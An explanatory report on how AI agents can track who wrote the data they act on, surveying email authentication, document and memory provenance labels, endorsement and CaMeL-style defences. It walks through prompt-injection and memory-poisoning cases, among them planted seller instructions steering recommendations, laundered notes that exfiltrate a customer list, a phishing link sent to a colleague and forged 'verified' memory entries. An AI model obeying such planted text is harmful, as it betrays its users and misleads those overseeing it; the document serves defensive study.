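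The same problem arises when the user pastes John's email into the chat, because John's words are then in a user message. They have no authority inside quotation marks, but few people add those. Without them, the rule, applied literally, would make every sentence John wrote the user's own instruction. Anthropic's rule handles this better, because Claude should treat a shared email as information however it is punctuated. But Claude then has to recognise where the user's words stop and John's begin.

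Typing "please do this" above the pasted email is a stronger delegation than telling the agent to "do what John's email asks", because the user selected the passage and has probably looked at it. They may still have missed something, since copied text can include characters that don't show on the screen.

### Consulting a source

Many requests send an agent to a source without giving that source any authority over the agent. For example, someone who asks an agent to compare three subscriptions and check each company's description of its own wants facts from those companies. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one company, which they call the provider, adds instructions for the agent to such a description.

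The provider in these experiments can write only content attached to its own product. It can't alter the product's listed facts, the agent's tools or the user's private data, and it knows nothing about the user. The attack depends on the agent's knowledge of the user. The planted instructions steer which product the agent puts forward, how it relates that product to the user's circumstances and what further help it offers. They contain no personal details because the agent supplies those, so the provider benefits from the user's data without ever seeing it.

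Each test offered three products and ended with a decision by a simulated user. There were 144 versions of the task, made up of 24 types of decision, two user profiles and three levels of how well the provider's product compared with its rivals. Only the provider's content changed between conditions. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models played the users. The main measure was:

gain = share of tests in which the user chose the product, with planted instructions − the same share with neutral content

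The gain averaged over the six simulated users was 77.4 percentage points in one agent environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third. It was positive in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. In longer conversations, the provider's goal could keep influencing how the agent answered objections even if the user never agreed.

Real people may be harder or easier to persuade than models playing them, so these figures don't predict sales. The product always met the user's core requirements, so the experiments don't show an agent talking people into something they can't use. But in a third of the tests, the product was weaker than its rivals on published quality and cost. When the researchers replayed proposals under controlled conditions, an accurate link between the user's needs and the product mattered more than extra detail, so the most persuasive part of the pitch could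 be true.

Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish material about a product doesn't include authority to direct the user's agent. A user who asks the agent to consult a company's page doesn't give the company that authority. The agent may use the price and features listed there, to the extent that the company is reliable, but it shouldn't treat a line about which product to recommend as an instruction.

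Asking for the user's approval does little to stop this attack, because the seller wants the user to approve the purchase. Dots need the user's consent for each purchase, but the user would see a suitable product with an accurate description and no sign that the seller had influenced the recommendation. A check for actions outside the user's request would also find nothing, since the user asked for a recommendation and the agent gave one.

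## How can a system establish who wrote a piece of data?

An agent can treat John's email as information only if it knows which words are John's. The text alone isn't enough evidence, because anyone can write "this is John" in an email. The evidence has to come from a system the writer doesn't control, such as the service that received the email or stored the document. Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of data and where it came from, and its quality varies a good deal between an inbox, a calendar and a shared drive.

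### Email

Email's original design let a sender put any address in the From field, the one mail programs display. Three later checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, make some of these forgeries detectable. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) explains how they fit together. It became the official standard in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

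Suppose an invoice arrives from accounts@plumber.example. The service that receives it can make three checks:

1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving service finds the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the sending server is on that domain's list. The return address is part of the exchange between the two servers, and it needn't match the From field.
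2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The sending service can attach a cryptographic signature that names a domain. The receiving service fetches that domain's public key and uses it to verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's private key signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since. But anyone who owns a domain can sign with it, and that domain needn't match the From field either.
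3. **DMARC.** The receiving service takes the domain from the From field and compares it with the domains that passed the other two checks. They have to "align". Under strict alignment the domains must be identical, while under relaxed alignment they need only belong to the same organisation, so billing.plumber.example would align with plumber.example. The owner of the From domain chooses which applies.

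A message therefore passes DMARC under this condition:

pass = the From domain has a DMARC record AND (SPF passes for an aligned domain OR DKIM passes for an aligned domain)

The owner also uses the record to say whether messages that fail should be given no special treatment, treated as suspicious, or rejected. The receiving service can ignore that preference.

These are the results for a real invoice and three false ones.

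| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plumber sends a real invoice | Pass for plumber.example | Pass for plumber.example | Pass |
| A thief uses their own server but puts the plumber's address in the From field | Pass for thief.example | Pass for thief.example | Fail, because neither domain aligns |
| A thief registers plumber-bills.example and sends an invoice from it | Pass for plumber-bills.example | Pass for plumber-bills.example | Pass |
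| A thief logs in to the plumber's mailbox and sends an invoice | Pass for plumber.example | Pass for plumber.example | Pass |

DMARC detects only forged From addresses. As Herr and Levine explain, a pass means that the domain's owner authorised its use in that message, not that the message is true, safe or wanted. The standard also doesn't cover lookalike domains or false display names, so an email can pass while showing the name of the recipient's chief executive.

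A pass also does not validate the part of the address before the @ sign. This may not matter much for a small business with its own domain. For an address at a large mail provider, a pass connects the message to the provider, and the user has to rely on the provider to stop one customer from sending mail as another.

Herr and Levine note that some authorised messages fail SPF or DKIM checks, so a failure doesn't prove forgery. Forwarding is a common reason. The forwarder's server isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate the DKIM signature. An agent should treat the author of a message that fails as unknown.

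*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses platform records of this kind to decide which values an agent may act on. The defence assumes that the sender of an authenticated email can't be forged, so an attacker can write anything in a message but can send it only from the attacker's own address. DMARC alone doesn't guarantee this, because it authenticates only the domain. The assumption holds if the sender's mail provider also controls who can use each mailbox.

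### Calendars, documents and drives

Calendar and document services mostly use logins to identify who wrote something. When someone creates an event or edits a file, the service can record which account made the change. This identifies the writer more precisely than DMARC does, but it works best when everyone uses the same service. An invitation from another service often arrives as a file attached to an email, and the sender's software fills in the organiser's name. The calendar then has no login to check, so the organiser's name is only as reliable as the checks on the email.

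A calendar usually attributes an event as a whole to its organiser. If the organiser lets guests change the event, the organiser's account name doesn't show who wrote the title or description. The attacks on Gemini in the earlier demonstrations used those two fields.

A file's access list shows who can edit it, which is evidence of who could have written the text. That is sometimes enough, because if only the user has ever had editing rights, the text came from the user's account. But a current list leaves out people who have lost access, and if anyone with the link can edit the file, the list doesn't name everyone who might have edited it.

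The revision history is better evidence because it links saved versions to the accounts that made them. Its detail depends on the service, which may combine edits made close together or show some editors as anonymous. The agent also has to receive the history, and a tool that returns a document as plain text discards it, even though the service still has it.

### How much text should one label cover?

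A provenance label is a machine-readable mark that carries provenance with the data. Its usefulness depends heavily on how much text it covers. Suppose the user is planning an office trip in a shared document that has been through four versions:

- In version 1, the user writes the date and a budget of £2,000.
- In version 2, a colleague, Maya, adds the venue and the number of the account that should receive the deposit, which ends in 4471.
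- In version 3, an outsider with the editing link adds a note about parking and replaces the account number with one ending in 9026.
- In version 4, the user corrects a spelling mistake.

The user then tells the agent to pay the deposit to the account that Maya put in the plan. A check outside the model accepts an account number only if its label names the user or Maya.

| What one label covers | How the system chooses the label | Is 9026 allowed? | Effect on the rest of the document |
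|---|---|---|---|
| The file | The file's owner, here the user | Yes, as the user's text | Everything the outsider wrote counts as the user's |
| The file | The least trusted person who edited it | No | The user's date and Maya's venue also count as the outsider's |
| A revision | Whoever saved that version | Yes, because the user saved version 4 | The whole of version 4 counts as the user's, and the whole of version 3 as the outsider's |
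| A passage | Whoever wrote that passage | No | The date and the venue keep their real authors |

Labelling by revision goes wrong because each version is a snapshot of the whole document, even though the person who saved it may have changed only one word. When the user corrects a spelling, the system labels the thief's account number as the user's own text. The system could go back to version 2, the last one before the outsider's edit, and recover the number ending in 4471, but it would then miss any genuine corrections that Maya made later.

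To label by passage, the system compares each version with the one before and attributes only the differences to the person who saved it. This gives the best result in the example, but it can still mislead. Suppose Maya wrote "do not pay before the inspection" and the outsider deleted "not". Every remaining word is Maya's, yet the sentence now has the opposite meaning. A safer system would label whole sentences with everyone who added or removed anything in them. It would block more of Maya's text, including sentences in which the outsider only fixed a comma.

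ROPE labels each file body or web page as a single untrusted block, unless a signature or something similar traces the whole block to one identity. This applies even to a file the user named in the request, because an attacker may have edited it. When a tool returns only plain text, no finer label is possible.

This kind of caution can also make legitimate tasks fail. In 411 tests without any attack, 96 tasks failed after ROPE had refused an action. In 83 of these, the value the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. A history of who wrote each passage might have helped with some shared files, but many sources don't have one.

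An order history is easier to divide because it already consists of fields. The shop's platform generates the order number and product number, while the seller writes the product's title and description. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the same coffee filters again. If the system labels the whole record as the user's own data, that label also covers any web address in the seller's description. If it labels the whole record as untrusted, the agent can't use the product number and the order fails. If it labels each field separately, the agent can reorder by product number and treat the description as the seller's claim.

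ROPE does this when the tool's schema, the specification of its output format, shows which fields hold the user's own data. If the schema doesn't separate them, ROPE treats the whole record as untrusted. It assigns labels based on the tool and the platform's stamp, without reading the text, so a persuasive description can't get a better label. The fields have to be separated before the record becomes continuous text in the agent's context. Otherwise, a seller could write a description that looks like a second order, much like the false records in Choi and colleagues' attacks.

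Even an accurate field label has a narrow meaning. A product number, for example, shows which listing the user bought from, but the seller may have changed what that listing offers since the purchase.

### Passing authorship to the agent

Many agents reach mail, files and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and tools. An MCP server offers tools, and a client in the AI application connects to the server and calls them. The MCP project released its current specification on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's *Tools* page (2026) allows three kinds of annotation on the content that a tool returns: the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change. A client can learn from these when a document changed, but not who changed it. An MCP server for mail can include the sender's address in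 its results, but MCP has no standard field for an author or a level of trust.

MCP has had four standard hints about tools since March 2025. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, can destroy anything, is safe to call twice, and deals with an "open world" of outside parties. The open-world hint is the closest to a provenance label, but it applies to a tool, not to individual results. A mailbox search would get the same hint whether it returned a stranger's message or one the user had sent.

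GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote SEP-1913, a proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP, because of gaps they found when running MCP in production. A November 2025 summary on GitHub includes an "attribution" field for results, as well as annotations on requests that would carry trust information from one tool call to the next. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed the open proposals. The July specification doesn't include the proposed fields.

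Some companies have built labels of their own without waiting for the standard.

| Mechanism | What it marks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool hints | How a tool behaves and whether it deals with outside parties | In the standard, though many servers omit them |
| MCP content annotations | Audience, priority and time of last change | In the standard |
| SEP-1913 | Attribution, privacy and sensitivity of results | Proposal |
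| GitHub's labels | Integrity and confidentiality of each tool result | Built into its MCP server, behind a preview setting |
| Microsoft's FIDES | Integrity and confidentiality of each piece of content | Released as an experimental feature |
| Chrome's untrusted-content hint | Tools whose results may include other people's text | Documented for developers, with experimental support |

According to the documentation for GitHub's labels on pkg.go.dev, there is a separate labelling function for each of many kinds of result, and a different service handles enforcement. The developer gokhanarkan explained that results from a search of issues, the discussion threads attached to a project, always get the label "untrusted" because users write them. Files in public projects also get this label as a whole, because anyone can contribute text to them. This is a cautious choice, since a project's maintainers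 normally decide which contributions to accept, but they may accept a contribution without vouching for every sentence in it.

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels the integrity of content as trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality as public or private. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes the same approach for emails, files, documents and chats, including data from other organisations' MCP servers.

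A label that says only "trusted" or "untrusted" is simple to enforce but doesn't identify the author. If the user asks the agent to pay the account that Maya put in the plan, the agent needs to know whether Maya or an outsider wrote the account details. A system that trusts only the user labels both of them "untrusted", and one that trusts all colleagues gives Maya the same label as everyone else in the company. An attribution field would work better for this request if it recorded the author of each passage, not just of the file.

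In Chrome, the hint is part of WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends it for tools that return user-generated or external data, and Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind the browser, marks the related developer interface as experimental. Separate guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends telling the model about the hint in its system instructions. The protection then depends partly on whether the model interprets the hint correctly.

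### Who vouches for the label?

A label is also data that somebody has to write. MCP's rules require clients to treat a server's hints about its tools as untrusted unless they trust the server. According to the project's March review, most clients in practice trust any installed server. A developer on DEV Community objected that SEP-1913 wouldn't change this, because the server would still declare its own labels and could declare false ones.

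The objection is strong when the server's origin is unknown. It matters less when the user's own mail provider runs the server, because the agent already relies on that provider to deliver messages unaltered. A provider that wanted to deceive the agent could already do so by changing the messages.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes using signed clearances to decide which servers an agent should trust. The idea came from trying to connect an agent safely to Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. MCP has no way to specify which servers an agent may use or how sensitive the data may be, and the clearances would add this. A clearance could stop an impostor from posing as Google's Gmail server, but it wouldn't show who wrote the emails, because the genuine server also delivers emails from attackers.

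Signed content depends less on an honest server, because the agent's software can check the author's signature itself. This could help with one of ROPE's failed tasks, in which the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it according to the bill's instructions. The supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment even though there was no attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that verified signatures could let such a check accept more sources. If the supplier signed its bills and the agent already had the supplier's public key, the agent could confirm that the account number came from the supplier.

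A system that verified a supplier's signature would still need to know that the user wanted to rely on that supplier. Ma and colleagues give the example of a cryptographically signed advertisement, which has perfect integrity but no authorisation if the user never asked for it. Signatures also require a way to connect a key with a person or company, and they cover only the exact text that the author signed. A summary of a signed bill therefore has no valid signature, a problem that affects labels on derived data in general.

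The agent's own records need protection too. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works relevant to tracing what agents do and what evidence they use. They recommend recording how each provenance record was created and what protects it from later changes. They found that the works rarely report records that reveal tampering or are attested by an independent component. The survey isn't exhaustive, and 17 of the works are preprints that haven't been peer reviewed, so this finding may not hold for commercial systems that haven't published their designs.

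Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced a result from what supports it. A log may show that the agent read the outsider's edit just before paying the deposit. The edit may therefore have influenced the payment, but that doesn't make the account number correct.

### Genuine accounts and other people's words

In some attacks, every stamp is accurate. Someone who has broken into the plumber's mailbox can continue an old conversation with the user, and a change of bank details is then a better warning sign than anything in the authentication results. Account stamps also don't distinguish a person from software acting for them, as when Gemini copied private meetings into a new event at a stranger's request.

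Lookalike domains are a different problem because the attacker owns the address. Software can compare an authenticated domain with a saved one letter by letter and detect a difference that a person would overlook. But when a plumber writes for the first time, there is no saved domain to compare against. The comparison can also fail if the user's contacts program automatically saves people who send mail, since the lookalike address may already be among the contacts.

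A message that a user forwards to their agent can pass DMARC for the user's domain even if a stranger wrote nearly all of it. If the user forwards the original as an attachment, its DKIM signature may survive, and the agent's software can check it. Ordinary forwarding copies the text into a new message without the original's DKIM signature. Quoted text in a reply is also unreliable evidence of authorship, because the person replying can alter it. If an email quotes the user as having approved a new account number, the agent can't confirm the approval by checking that email and would have to look for the original in the user's sent mail.

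Honest colleagues can also pass on hostile material without knowing it. If Maya copies a supplier's instructions from a website into the plan, the revision history correctly records that she added them, but not that they came from the website. She may not have noticed everything she copied.

In one of ROPE's tests, a colleague, Bob, had posted a link to an article in a group chat. The user asked the agent to summarise the article and send the summary to another colleague, Alice. Text planted in the article led the agent to send Alice a phishing link as well as the summary. Bob's account and post were genuine, but his stamp didn't cover the article behind the link. ROPE had no basis for trusting the article, but it allowed the message because the user had named Alice as the recipient, and it didn't restrict where the words in the message came from. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against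 ROPE in the main tests, 19 had the same planted goal.

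## What happens to provenance when data is copied, summarised or remembered?

Like Bob and Maya, agents pass on other people's words. An agent might summarise an email, save the useful part as a note and read the note a week later. The agent wrote both the summary and the note, so even an accurate record of who wrote the note identifies only the agent, not the person who wrote the email.

### How an outsider's words become the agent's own

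*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent puts this in its own words and saves it. Weeks later the user mentions backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list. Louck calls this laundering, because the rewriting removes the evidence that the instruction came from outside. Signing each note wouldn't help. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that the agent did write the summary, so its signature is valid.

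Losing track of who said something can cause problems even when the text is true and not malicious. Suppose an agent's memory contains the sentence "The user lives in Seattle". The agent may update the user's profile if the user said so, but should ask first if a third party did. The saved sentence is the same in both cases. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 350 pairs of histories built on this pattern to test seven ways of writing memories with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims gained authority that their source didn't have. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the agents saved 26.0% of the claims that lacked the user's authority, and about two-thirds of the saved claims gained authority.

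Summaries can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), four models turned a hedged remark into a confident statement in at least four out of five attempts. A memory can therefore lose the evidence of a statement's reliability as well as its authority.

### Carrying labels forward

The standard remedy goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on information flow, which Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, apply to agents. Each item carries a set of labels that name its sources. When the agent makes a new item, the item gets every label of everything that contributed to it:

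L(new) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the contributing items, including the user's request. Rewording can't remove a label, because the software works out the set without looking at the words.

Suppose the plumber emails an account number, and the user asks the agent to summarise the email and remember anything useful. A week later, the user asks it to pay the plumber's bill.

| Step | What contributes | Label set |
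|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The plumber's text | {plumber} |
| The user asks for a summary | The user's words | {user} |
| The agent writes the summary | The request and the email | {user, plumber} |
| The agent saves the account number in memory | The summary | {user, plumber} |
| A week later, the user asks for the payment | The user's words | {user} |
| The agent prepares the payment | The new request and the memory entry | {user, plumber} |

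A system that allows payments only when every label is "user" blocks this payment, even though the email is a week old and the agent has rewritten it twice. The check has to look at every label because the user is one of the sources for almost everything an agent does. Without the union rule, the memory entry would carry only the label {agent}, and a system that trusted its own agent would allow the payment.

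The rule must also cover tools. Louck notes that a trusted tool may return an attacker's text, so its output should inherit the labels of the inputs the agent gave it. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places to make it look confirmed, but the union of untrusted labels is still untrusted.

Labels also make it possible to clean up after an attack. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models through 60 simulated sessions of office work in which some documents contained planted false details and instructions. Motwani then withdrew those documents. Without labels, each agent kept between 67% and 93% of the planted items it had saved, because its notes didn't record where they came from. With labels, the software removed them all. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories it removed with them.

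### When almost everything is untrusted

Suppose the agent also reads an email from the dentist, an invitation from an organiser and a message from a seller before it prepares the plumber's payment. Its context now carries the labels {user, plumber, dentist, organiser, seller}. The user then says, "Remind me to ring my sister on Saturday." Every word of the reminder comes from the user, but the software can't see which parts of the context the model used, so the reminder gets all five labels. If the agent saves the reminder, any later session that loads it starts with all five labels.

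Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this "label creep". A simple calculation shows how fast it happens. If a share q of the items come from outsiders, and the agent reads n of them at random, the chance that its context is still free of untrusted labels is:

P(clean) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If one item in five comes from an outsider, an agent that reads ten items has about an 11% chance of reading nothing written by an outsider. In most inboxes, outsiders write a much larger share of the items.

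Memory makes the problem worse because agents regularly merge entries on the same topic. In one of Motwani's set-ups, the software could merge something the user had said with an outsider's note. The merged entry was labelled untrusted and expired after 20 sessions, so the agent lost the user's own statement. Models that followed the labels then asked for the same details again. Without an attack, 80 of the 155 questions Gemini 3.8 Flash asked were about something the simulated user had already told it. The repeated questions stopped when the software kept trusted and untrusted entries separate.

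Dividing the work among several agents limits how far labels spread. Gregory and colleagues simulated this without running any language models. Their labels marked sensitive data, but untrusted labels would spread in the same way. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it entirely. In the most connected arrangements, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

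Another approach is to keep only the labels of inputs that affected the result. In tests with a small model, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Ouyang and Hou estimate how strongly each source influenced a new memory and ignore influences below a threshold. These estimates can shrink with every rewrite. In one of their tests, a threshold of up to 0.30 looked safe after one rewrite, but it had to be 0.10 or lower to remain safe after five.

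Zhan and colleagues label each memory according to the one message that best supports it. In their test, this reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0%, and the agents still completed about 40% of legitimate tasks. When they instead gave every memory the least trusted label of any possible source (the union rule), task success fell to about 5%, according to Motwani. The finer labels are more useful, but they depend on a model correctly judging where a claim came from, and a wrong judgement can let an attacker's text through. The union rule errs only by blocking too much, provided the record of inputs is complete.

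### Endorsement

A system that can only add labels will eventually refuse most useful actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as a deliberate decision to treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the user could check the account number in a plumber's email against a paper invoice and endorse the number for paying the plumber, while everything else in the email stays unendorsed.

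The user can make this decision, or delegate it to a bookkeeper, because it is the user's money. The plumber can't endorse the number by sending it again. Nor should the agent endorse it, since the agent's judgement may rest on the same email. Louck allows an untrusted value to determine an action only when the user has just authorised that exact action, or when at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company's internal register and a bank, confirm the value.

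The record of an endorsement also needs protection. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) requires the platform to store this record separately from the memory's text, so an attacker gains nothing by writing "the user confirmed this" in an email. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) likewise prevents the model from creating an authorisation. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an endorsed value stays untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement step. Without this rule, an email could lead the agent to endorse the email's own contents.

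Motwani measured the effect of endorsement when there is no attack. Each run included 15 legitimate details that came only from outside documents. The first time the agent needed to act on one, the user had to supply or confirm it, and the software then stored it as the user's own statement. This reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for all six models. The extra work for the user therefore grew with the number of outside facts, and reusing a fact added none.

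The simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might look up the account number in the same email and read it back to the agent, so the attacker's number would reach the agent as the user's own statement. People also approve things carelessly. When the simulated user approved half of the false values, 15.3% of the planted items succeeded with Llama 4 Maverick, which kept proposing them, compared with 4.0% or less with the other models.

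### Text that waits

In a May 2026 study of such delayed attacks, Maloyan and Namiot define a "sleeper channel" as a route by which an outsider's text enters an agent, stays there in some form and later causes an action without further contact from the attacker. They classify these attacks by what holds the text in the meantime and by how far the effect is from the point of entry. The text may be held in the current context, long-term memory, a skill the agent has written for itself, a file or a scheduled job. The effect may come in a later session, through another channel, against another person or in a program other than the agent.

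Their main example uses OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. A stranger's email recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary with the address. Days later, the user asks it to set up the health check from that email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's address. OpenClaw lets only its owner create scheduled jobs, but that rule doesn't block this one because the owner asked for it. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent had the right permission but no record of who had supplied a crucial detail, in this case the address.

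The proposed defence checks each consequential action outside the model:

allow(a) only if L(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly a

T is the set of trusted sources. L(a) includes the labels of everything that has entered the context since the session began, so labels accumulate as the session goes on. The defence does not prevent this label creep and uses approvals to get around it. Each approval covers one action with all its details, can be used only once, and expires.

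Maloyan and Namiot give a proof sketch that every action the defence allows meets this condition. The theorem rests on seven assumptions:

1. Every read and write passes through the checking software.
2. Labels come from authenticated sources, and the model can't edit them.
3. The software can list everything that contributed to an action, and blocks the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only through a protected channel that the model can't write to.
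5. Nobody can forge an approval.
6. The software keeps a lasting record of used approvals, so none works twice.
7. Nobody can find two actions with the same digital fingerprint, which is what ties an approval to its action.

The first and third are especially hard to meet for an agent that can run other programs, because those programs may read and write data without the checking software detecting it. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the agent. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the owner approves the wrong address.

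The paper reports no measurements from a deployed system and leaves the defence's effectiveness and overhead to a later study. The researchers wrote a reference version with 42 tests and connected five of its ten checkpoints to a partial imitation of OpenClaw's scheduling code. They also ran a small trial in which they gave a model the saved note together with OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content. The model still created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts. This shows that a warning can fail, but the trial covered one unnamed model in one scenario, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

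### Forged records of past reasoning

The second assumption fails if an attacker can write labels. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) tested such an attack. The attacker in that paper can write directly to the agent's memory, perhaps through a compromised plug-in, a shared memory store or an insider's access, and so has much more power than a stranger with only an email address.

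The forged entries imitate the agent's log of its own decisions, and the attacker marks them as verified and written by the agent. They record that a safety check has already taken place, without giving any orders, so repeating the check seems unnecessary. The attacker adds three such entries and then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

The researchers tested simulated agents that imported patient records, answered questions and shopped. They ran 50 trials for each condition and counted a success only if the same agent acted safely with an empty memory. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini:

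| Agent's task | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing patient records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The results for patient records were the same with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The other two agents could also see search results or product listings when deciding, which probably explains why the forged entries had less effect on them. A-MemGuard, an earlier defence, looks for memories that disagree with the rest. It failed because the forged entries had become the majority.

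SENTINEL, the defence built by Karamchandani and colleagues, has five layers. Its provenance layer accepted the forged entries because it relied on the source the attacker declared. The protection came from another layer, which looks for signs of forgery such as stock phrases or a claim of more past runs than the memory contains. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But the researchers took the stock phrases from their own attack's templates, and when they reworded the forged entries to avoid the patterns, the forgery-detection layer gave no significant protection.

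It would be safer for the memory software itself to record which program wrote each entry. A compromised plug-in then couldn't pose as the agent. An attacker with direct access to the storage still could, unless the agent signed its entries with a key the attacker didn't have.

### Later requests and other agents

In August 2026, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extended labels across successive requests. In its example, the user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA plans each request in full before opening any outside data, and stores each result with its labels and a short description. On Tuesday the planning model receives only the description, so text planted in the invoice can't change the plan. When the plan retrieves the account number, it also retrieves the labels stored on Monday.

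To test this, Girrens and Wang took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking work, and split each into two to five requests. With the label checks on, the agent retrieved an available earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where it needed one. But when no attack was present, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because legitimate tasks often used outside data in consequential actions.

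The attack success rate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Girrens and Wang note that these attacks were a weak test of text that takes effect only on a later request, so the labels may help more than this result suggests. SPA has no endorsement step, which they leave to future work, so a strict policy would block Tuesday's payment even if the invoice were genuine.

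Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent passes work to another. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (October 2026) studied this problem in *Agentic AI Defense* for agents that use MCP. In their attack, the logo in an email signature contains a hidden instruction that becomes readable only when a tool decodes the image. Their defence, "decode-time provenance binding", labels the decoded text as untrusted as soon as the tool produces it. The MCP software signs the label and keeps its own record of what each agent has received.

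The signature prevents a compromised agent from changing "untrusted" to "trusted" before passing the text to a system that has no access to the record. The agent could still present a genuine "trusted" label that belonged to something else, which the record prevents. All 24 test attacks succeeded against the undefended agents, 15 against a keyword scanner and none against the full defence. A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24 when everything ran within one system, so the signatures matter mainly when labels travel between systems.

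The defence marks text as untrusted only if a listed decoding tool produced it or something already untrusted contributed to it, so something else has to label the ordinary text of an email. If a decoding tool is missing from the list, its output counts as trusted. An agent can also lose the label by paraphrasing the text in a message that doesn't pass through the MCP software.

Yocam and colleagues included an endorsement step. Without it, their defence blocked one of three legitimate tasks, which was to pay an invoice whose number a tool had read from an image. Once a person or a policy could endorse that specific number, with a record of the decision, all three tasks succeeded. An attack through the same tool still failed because the attacker couldn't make the endorsement.

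## Can rules outside the model enforce provenance without blocking useful work?

An accurate provenance label has no effect unless some part of the system acts on it. The model is unreliable for this because it may act on planted text despite a warning, as it did in Maloyan and Namiot's trial. Ordinary code is more dependable. Every tool call passes through the agent's software, which can check the call against a set of rules and refuse it, however persuasive the email that prompted it.

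The difficulty is choosing rules that still let the agent move the dentist's appointment and pay the plumber.

### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses ideas from the dual-LLM pattern, Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent's work between two language models. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything else. For "pay the plumber's latest invoice", the program might be:

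1. Find the latest email from the plumber.
2. Get the amount and account number from it, using the quarantined model.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The program is complete before the agent opens the invoice, so text in the invoice can't add a fourth step that forwards the mailbox. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe this as isolating control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them).

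Planted text can still corrupt a value, for instance by making the quarantined model return a thief's account number. CaMeL therefore records the source of each value and applies information-flow rules to the program as it runs. A rule might block any account number taken from an email, or allow only those from the plumber's address. Someone has to write these rules for each set of tools.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, which pairs each ordinary task with every attack goal in the same simulated environment, such as banking or the messaging service Slack. It has 36 attack goals and uses programmed checks to determine whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL kept attack success near zero on this benchmark while completing many tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that all 105 attacks in the Slack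 environment failed against CaMeL even with its policies switched off. The fixed program alone stopped those attacks, so they are a poor test of how well the policies protect individual values.

A fixed plan also makes mathematical proof easier. The strictest definition of security would require that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data, but an agent that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Write V(a, s) for what an attacker observes after sending text a when the user's private data is s, and V₀ for the same thing with the reference agent. The agent is secure if, for any two possible values s₁ and s₂ of the private data:

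V(a, s₁) ≠ V(a, s₂) for some a ⇒ V₀(b, s₁) ≠ V₀(b, s₂) for some b

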